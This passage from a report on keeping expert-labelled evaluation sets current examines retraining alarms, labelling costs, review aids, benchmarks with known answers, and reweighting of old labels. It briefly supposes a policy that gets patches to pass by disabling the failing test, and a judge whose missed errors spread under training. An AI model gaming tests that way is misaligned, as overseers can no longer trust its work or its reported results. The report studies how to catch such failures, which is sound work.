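An alarm seems more efficient than either, because the developer would pay for a renewal only when something had changed. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared alarms with fixed schedules in 3,933 runs of simple classifiers on changing data. Each classifier could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other used a statistical test for a change in the error rate. The table gives average accuracy on simulated data after the change, for classifiers that stayed the same between retrainings.

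| When the classifier retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test found a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Fixed dates clearly beat the alarms when the change was sudden or gradual. The alarms did slightly better when the data kept switching between two states, but that difference could be due to chance. The threshold alarm typically reacted to noise and used up two-thirds or more of its budget before the real change. The statistical test used too little of its budget, only 30% when the change was gradual.

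A developer could reduce false alarms by requiring a minimum wait between renewals. In Dasari's runs, the threshold alarm's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7% when each retraining took longer, because the alarm could no longer use up its whole budget early. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) requires its system to wait at least 800 steps between retrainings. The system can request at most 3,000 labels, and each label arrives 50 steps after the request.

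A fixed schedule can also fail if the work takes longer than the interval between renewals. Dasari's classifiers took 520 steps to retrain but were scheduled to retrain every 500, so they missed every other date and retrained about 10 times instead of 20. Similarly, suppose a developer plans to renew 2,000 transcripts every 16 weeks, but its team needs 19 weeks to do it. If the team can't start a new set before finishing the last, it will renew the set only every 32 weeks.

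These classifiers were far simpler than a language model, and they received the correct answer after every prediction for free. The developer of a policy has to pay for each answer, so an alarm based on errors is less attractive than it was in Dasari's runs. It would be less attractive still if errors were rare. On a dataset in which 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent, the statistical test wasted its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings.

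### What would an alarm for a trusted set cost?

Suppose experts label 30 current transcripts a week and the developer orders a full renewal if the judge disagrees with at least six of the labels. In the earlier coding example, the judge's false acceptance rate doubled from 20% to 40%, which would raise its total disagreement with the experts from about 10% to 17%. A single weekly check would detect this change only 38% of the time, and at least one of three weekly checks would detect it about three times in four. Even if nothing changed, the developer would order at least one full renewal in almost half of all eight-week periods.

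The checks would cost about $6,400 a week, or $51,000 over eight weeks, 80% of the price of a full renewal. They make sense only if the developer keeps the labels and uses them as a rolling set. Experts would label 240 transcripts in eight weeks anyway, so the alarm would cost nothing extra.

Some warning signs require no new labels. Meta tracks how often its reward models prefer a new version's replies to the old version's. For version 12 of the character model, this win rate was 70.7% on user conversations, above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning. The threshold is based mainly on one bad version, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

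Alarms based on the outputs alone can also react to changes that don't matter. In the fraud dataset, 190 of 428 measured features had shifted between the earlier and later data, yet the classifiers' accuracy did not consistently fall. Similarly, a policy may start writing longer answers without changing how often the judge is wrong about them.

Chen and Pan had more success with an alarm that compares the judge's current scores with those of a saved earlier copy. When the gap is large compared with recent gaps, the program sends three images from a group of 12 to the outside panel. For the same number of outside scores, this worked better than scoring at a constant rate, especially when the budget was tight.

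Chen and Pan's result probably differs from Dasari's partly because their threshold adjusts to the budget. To have the panel score one image in 16, the program sets the threshold so that about a quarter of the training steps exceed it. It therefore can't use up the budget early or leave most of it unused. A developer could copy this by ranking recent weeks by some free warning signal and assigning extra labels to the worst quarter. But Chen and Pan's outside scores came from models within moments, while experts have to be available when the warning comes.

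The arrival of a new model is the easiest trigger to observe, and it fits the sudden drop in Meta's data. The developer can have experts label outputs in small batches and stop once it is clear whether to release or reject the update. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) studies how few labels such decisions need. When the judge's stated probabilities were wrong, the paper's method needed 1.95 times as many labels if it kept relying on them than if it refitted them. A judge that is overconfident or favors one version therefore makes each update more expensive to check.

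For a developer with a new version about every seven weeks, a mixed schedule seems best. Experts could label 15 transcripts a week, then 195 at each new version, for the same total of 300. The weekly labels would give some warning of trouble during training and keep the experts in practice, but the smaller batch would measure each new version less precisely. If 20% of a version's outputs are wrong, 195 labels should include 39 errors, compared with 60 in 300 labels, which raises the standard error of a 10% false acceptance rate from 3.9 points to 4.8.

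## What can make renewal cheaper, and what does each saving give up?

A developer can cut the cost of a renewal by helping experts read faster, sending them only the outputs a model is uncertain about, giving tasks with known answers to the policy, or adjusting old labels to fit the new policy. One published method needed people to label only 6% to 7% of the data, and another labels new transcripts for almost nothing. But a trusted set is meant to reveal the errors a judge misses, and several of these methods save money by checking for fewer of those errors.

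### Can a tool help experts read faster?

Searching for mistakes takes labelers so much time that a tool showing them where to look could save many hours. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents one for agent transcripts. The tool turns a transcript into a nested list of steps and shows the labeler a few questions about each step, such as "Was this step correct?" A language model can suggest the questions after reading ten sample runs. It then drafts the answers, and the labeler keeps or changes each one.

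Drafting the answers for one run takes three to five seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. Huang and colleagues had two models label the same six runs, and 20 of the 22 answers matched. That is good agreement for a small test, but two models can agree on a wrong answer. The paper does not report how much expert time the drafts save or how often people accept wrong ones.

*From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a similar aid for very long runs. Experts first define success, the milestones and the grading rules. Automated scanners then search the transcript, and an AI judge adds comments. The reviewer receives a short account of the run and its key decisions, with links to the original passages. The links let the reviewer check the account but not find what it omits. The abstract gives no measured saving, and it lists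 as an open question where helping reviewers ends and judging for them begins.

Speeding up the first reading may save less time than expected. In TRAIL, the first reading took about 35 of the 115 minutes spent on each transcript, and checking the labels took the rest. A tool that halved the first reading would cut the total by only 15%. To save more, it would also have to shorten the checks or make some unnecessary.

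The largest savings would come from having experts read only the passages a scanner flags, but they would then miss every error the scanner missed.

Other tools change the form of the work being checked. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A reader can then check one module at a time and take the earlier ones as given. In one proof of an olympiad problem, an early lemma showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma took this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which doesn't follow (the set could contain 1 and −2). The error is easier to see with the premise written next to the argument.

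Barkallah and colleagues tested the format on an automated checker. On the *Hard2Verify* proofs, the checker found about 90% of the wrong steps with or without the rewriting, but raised fewer false alarms with it. With the rewriting, the checker also found significantly more of the known errors in 100 research papers. People may benefit too, since they also lose track of long arguments.

The rewritten proof may differ from the original. If the model fills a gap while rewriting, the expert will approve an argument that the policy never made. Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the two versions and repair any differences, but the same model translates the proof and checks it. An expert should therefore have the original at hand.

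Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, has a model expand each step of a proof by writing out the missing detail, listing the facts it uses and supporting any outside theorem with a proof or a citation. The model accepts the proof only if it can do this for every step. On 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, this method rejected all 10 flawed proofs, whereas a model that judged each proof as a whole missed two. However, the step-level method also failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. In one of these, the model did not assume that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted.

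An expert could settle that objection quickly, so a list of unverified steps might be a good starting point for a human reviewer. But ten flawed proofs are too few to justify skipping the other steps. A method that misses a fifth of flawed proofs would still catch all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

A proper trial of any of these tools would randomly assign outputs to assisted and unassisted reviewers, deliberately include some wrong suggestions, and record how many minutes reviewers spent and which wrong suggestions they accepted. None of these four projects reports such a trial. The closest human evidence is the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, but its participants could rarely solve the problems themselves, so experts may respond differently.

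### What happens if people label only the doubtful items?

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, try to find the labels that a model probably got wrong and send only those to people. The data are pairs of replies, and each label says which reply is better. The method works in rounds:

1. A general model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. A reward model learns from these labels and then scores the same pairs.
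3. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the original label.
4. People relabel a batch of pairs near the bottom of the ranking. At the very bottom, the program reverses the labels without asking anyone.
5. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the original labels with which the old reward model agreed most strongly.

The method relies on the reward model learning GPT-4o's usual preferences. When GPT-4o mistakenly gives a pair a label that departs from those preferences, the reward model's prediction conflicts with the label and the pair ranks at the bottom.

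On 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies, GPT-4o's labels alone gave 74.7% accuracy. With human labels for 6% of the pairs, or about 9,700, the reward model reached 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained on the resulting labels did slightly better than policies trained on human labels for every pair. When Xu and colleagues ran the rounds without human labels, accuracy on the chatbot data stayed near 75%.

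However, some of the "human" labels in this test came from a model. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed the 20% to 25% of labels that didn't match its predictions. They did this because both datasets contain many labeling mistakes, and policies trained on the revised labels did perform better. But the reversals also removed many of the cases where people and a reward model really differ. A method that relies on a reward model should perform poorly on those cases, so the saving with real experts is probably smaller.

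The method also can't find errors that the general model makes consistently. Suppose GPT-4o consistently rates replies with invented citations higher. The reward model learns to score citations highly, so it agrees strongly with those labels and ranks them at the top, and the program keeps them as training data for the next round. People check a sample of the top-ranked labels, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch a basic misunderstanding of the task.

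This is a serious gap for a trusted set, because the judge's confident mistakes include false acceptances that the developer needs to count. Experts could fill the gap by also labeling a random sample of the confident verdicts, but that would shrink the saving. If 1% of the outputs that the judge confidently passes are wrong, experts who label 300 of them at random will find only about three errors. Targeted labels are therefore more useful for repairing a judge than for measuring it.

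### Can a developer build tasks with known answers?

In *MAADBENCH*, Ma and colleagues avoid expert labels by assembling tasks from parts with known answers. A team of AI agents has to escape from a virtual room by solving up to four puzzles. In each puzzle, the agents find a clue, solve the mathematics or programming problem in it, and use the answer to adjust the reading of a clock, compass, thermometer or scale. The room also contains fake clues and broken instruments.

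One clue contains two short programs. The first returns 3, and the second uses that 3 to return 16. The benchmark's rules add 1,000,000, so the agents must raise a thermometer's reading by 1,000,016 kelvins. The thermometer reads 88 °C, and a change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius, so the correct new reading is 1,000,104 °C. The program that generates the room stores the correct clue, the answer to the problem, the correct instrument and the final reading. It can therefore label every action as right or wrong, including an agent's choice of clue or use of a conversion tool.

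When a new model appears, the developer runs it on the same rooms or on newly generated ones, and the program labels the transcripts. Ma and colleagues produced 5,200 transcripts with five models this way for $394 in model fees, or about eight cents per transcript. At that price, 300 transcripts would cost about $23, compared with $64,000 for the expert-labeled set in the earlier example.

Ma and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to relabel other collections of transcripts, including MAST, which a language model labeled with some human checks. They assume a wage of $20 an hour, which is below the average even for general AI trainers. The last column repeats the calculation at Mercor's average of $111 an hour.

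| Collection | Who or what labels it | Per transcript at $20 an hour | Per transcript at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | People, 115 minutes in total | $38 | $213 |
| Who&When | Three experts, 27.5 minutes in total | $9.20 | $51 |
| MAST | A language model and some people | more than $1 | not known |
| *MAADBENCH* | A program with stored answers | about $0 | about $0 |

The zero excludes the cost of designing the rooms, which the developer pays at the start and again whenever the tasks become too easy. The tasks were not yet too easy for Claude Opus 4.8, which escaped from 48% of the rooms, or GPT-5.4, which escaped from 24%.

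Labeling every action also catches errors that checking only the outcome would miss. For four of the five models, 7.7% to 12.2% of the faulty actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 30.4%, largely because of formatting errors. Every wrong choice of which puzzle to solve next was hidden in this way. The agents could solve the puzzle they had chosen, but doing so might lock an instrument they needed later.

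The results also support renewing a trusted set for each model. DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong puzzle but identified the right clue only 46% of the time. GPT-5.4 identified the right clue 98% of the time but chose the wrong puzzle in about a third of cases. Ma and colleagues then tested 25 methods of detecting faulty actions, including AI judges. They measured how often each method rated a randomly chosen faulty action as more suspicious than a sound one, where guessing would give 50%. One AI judge's result differed by almost 38 percentage points depending on which model produced the transcripts. The same program produced all the labels, so inconsistent labeling can't explain the difference.

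### Do constructed errors resemble natural ones?

The tasks in *MAADBENCH* are artificial escape rooms, but the models make their own mistakes, which is more realistic than planting errors in correct work. Unlike in most real tasks, the agents follow a fixed sequence of actions, and a program can check the answer to each one. A real patch may pass every test and still be badly designed, so a judge's false acceptance rate on escape rooms may not match its rate on patches.

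The rooms may also be less new than they seem, because the mathematics problems in their clues come from a public set of 1,319, and a model may have memorized some of those. A model is still unlikely to have seen a particular room before, since there are up to about 10³⁷ possible combinations.

Planted errors give the developer more control, because the developer can introduce a fault into a correct transcript or program and know where it is. But this only tests faults that someone thought of or that a program can generate, and a new policy's most troublesome errors may be ones nobody expected.

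A natural error also tends to affect the work that follows. In *MAADBENCH*, agents that picked the wrong clue often then calculated the wrong answer and entered the wrong reading. The detection methods found the first error in such a chain slightly less often than similar isolated errors, but most methods found errors in the middle of the chain more often. If a developer changes one line in a finished transcript, the later steps won't reflect the change, and the mismatch may make the error easier to find. Inserting the error and letting the agent continue from there would be more realistic.

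The developer can test whether planted errors resemble natural ones by running the judge on both, using the same kind of task. If the judge missed 10 of 100 planted errors but 25 of 100 natural ones, the planted errors would make it look much better than it is. But if the policy errs 5% of the time, finding 100 natural errors takes about 2,000 expert labels, so the developer could afford this comparison only occasionally.

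Constructed tasks are probably more useful as a warning than as a replacement for expert labels. They show how the judge handles the current policy's mistakes, and they are cheap enough to rerun every week. If the judge suddenly passes more mistakes on them, the developer has a good reason to order expert labels for real tasks.

### What can machine-checked proofs label?

A program can check the steps of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so no expert has to. Barkallah and colleagues explain that this works because each step has one exact meaning and each part has explicit assumptions and conclusions. They add that translating research mathematics into such a language can take experts months or years, even with AI help, partly because the libraries of formal definitions are incomplete. That obstacle is shrinking quickly, as the many formal proofs in OpenAI's October release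 show.

The labels are one-sided, however, because a formal proof shows that a result is right, but the lack of one doesn't show that it is wrong. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 proofs, 420 of them have faithful formal versions, and the judge passes 400 of those 420. The judge's true acceptance rate on those proofs is about 95%. The other 580 are an unknown mixture of right and wrong, so the developer still doesn't know the false acceptance rate. Sometimes a program can prove that a claimed result is false, but if the result is true and only the argument is invalid, an expert still has to find the flaw.

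The formal version may also differ from the written proof, as it did for the Navier–Stokes result, so someone has to compare the two before the formal version can be used to label the written one. Proofs that a model can formalize may be more routine than the rest, in which case the judge's accuracy on them would overstate its accuracy on proofs overall.

### Can old labels be adjusted to a new policy?

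A developer may already have hundreds of labels for an earlier version of the policy. If the new version produces the same kinds of output in different proportions, the developer can give more weight to the old labels that resemble its work:

weight = share of this kind among the new policy's outputs / its share among the old policy's outputs

Suppose 80 of an old set's 100 faulty patches are short and 20 are long. The judge passed eight of each, so its false acceptance rate was 16%. Among the new policy's faulty patches, 40% are short and 60% are long. Each old short patch therefore gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each long one a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3:

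(8 × 0.5 + 8 × 3) / (80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3) = 28 / 100 = 28%

The estimate is correct if the judge treats new short patches like the old short ones and new long patches like the old long ones. But it is less precise, because it depends mostly on the 20 long patches. A standard formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be as precise. Here that number is 100² / 200 = 50, half the actual number of labels.

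Reweighting fails when the new policy does something the old one rarely did. Suppose the new policy gets 20% of its patches to pass by disabling the failing test, while the old policy did so in 0.1% of its patches. A set of 300 old patches would contain no examples of this about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). The estimate would then leave out a fifth of the new policy's work without any sign of a problem. If the set contained one example, its label would have a weight of 200.

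Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. They weight each labeled reply by the current policy's probability of writing it divided by the original policy's. The method requires the original policy to have had some chance of writing anything the current policy might write. Language models meet this condition in theory, because they give every possible text a probability above zero, but a small labeled set may still contain no examples of the kind of reply the current policy writes.

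Long outputs make the weights extreme. If the new policy is just 1% more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the weight for the whole output is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the method's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes about four times as many labels. To avoid this, they raised each weight to the power of 0.001 in their language experiments. That turns a weight of 21,000 into 1.01, so the old labels counted almost equally.

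In one summarization test, judged by a large reward model instead of humans, a policy trained with Ackermann and colleagues' method beat a reference summary 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9% with standard training. Part of the gain came from a change they also made to the rule that keeps the policy close to an earlier version. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The method may still be worthwhile for training, where a biased reward model can produce a better policy, but in a trusted set the same bias would directly distort the judge's measured error rate.

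A developer can also train a model to ignore the differences between old and new outputs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes one such method, DIAL. One part of the model learns to distinguish labeled old examples from unlabeled new ones, while the rest learns to represent both kinds similarly and to predict the labels on the old examples.

This worked well when the old and new texts were similar. In one test, the labels were for tidied-up legal questions and answers from Reddit, and the new texts were the untidy originals. DIAL's accuracy was 76%, compared with 71% without adaptation and 77% for a model trained on labels for the untidy texts. But in a test that used labels for short fragments of arguments to score long student essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with the true scores only from 0.508 to 0.556. A model trained on labeled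 essays reached 0.855, so DIAL closed about 14% of the gap.

The essay test is closer to a developer's problem, because policies tend to move from short outputs to long ones. Wu and Choudhury also prove an upper bound on the error for new texts, which grows with their distance from the old ones. Adapted labels are therefore least dependable after the policy changes a lot, when the developer most needs to know how well the judge is working.

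### What if the tool and the judge miss the same errors?

A tool can make expert labels more accurate and still make the trusted set a worse measure of the judge. Suppose 100 outputs are faulty and the judge passes 40 of them, so its actual false acceptance rate is 40%. For simplicity, assume experts never fail a good output.

| How the experts work | Faulty outputs they miss | Missed outputs that the judge also passes | Judge's measured false acceptance rate |
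|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20 | 8 | 32 / 80 = 40% |
| With a tool unlike the judge | 15 | 6 | 34 / 85 = 40% |
| With a tool that resembles the judge | 15 | 14 | 26 / 85 = 31% |

Experts who work alone miss 20 errors, but these are unrelated to the judge's mistakes, so the judge's measured rate is still accurate. With either tool, experts miss only 15, but the tool that resembles the judge also lowers the judge's measured rate. If the developer then trains the policy against that judge, the errors that both the judge and the tool miss may become more common, and the next assisted renewal may not reveal the increase.

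This can happen when a model writes the summary, drafts the labels, rewrites the proof or chooses what experts see. Using a model other than the judge for these tasks should help, although models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Stored answers and formal proof checkers avoid the problem because no model influences their verdicts.

The most direct safeguard is a blind subset, a random sample of outputs that experts also label without the tool. Suppose assistance halves the time needed to label 300 transcripts, from 575 hours to about 288. If other experts label 60 of the same transcripts blind, at 115 minutes each, they add 115 hours. The total rises to about 403 hours, and the time saved falls from 50% to 30%. The developer can use the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the assisted ones, much as expert labels are used to correct a judge's scores.

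A blind subset of this size will detect only large effects. If 20% of the outputs are faulty, it should contain about 12 faulty ones. Suppose the tool causes experts to miss 15% of the faults they would otherwise have found. Even if the blind labels are perfect, there is a 14% chance (0.85¹²) that the subset will contain no such misses. The developer can combine results across renewals, but has to start again if the tool changes. After four renewals with the same tool, it would have about 48 faulty outputs and should see about seven such misses.

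A cheaper check is to plant wrong suggestions and count how many the experts accept. Experts can also give a verdict before they see the tool's suggestion, then decide whether to change it. This saves little time because they still have to read the whole output, but the changes show how often the tool corrects them and how often it misleads them.
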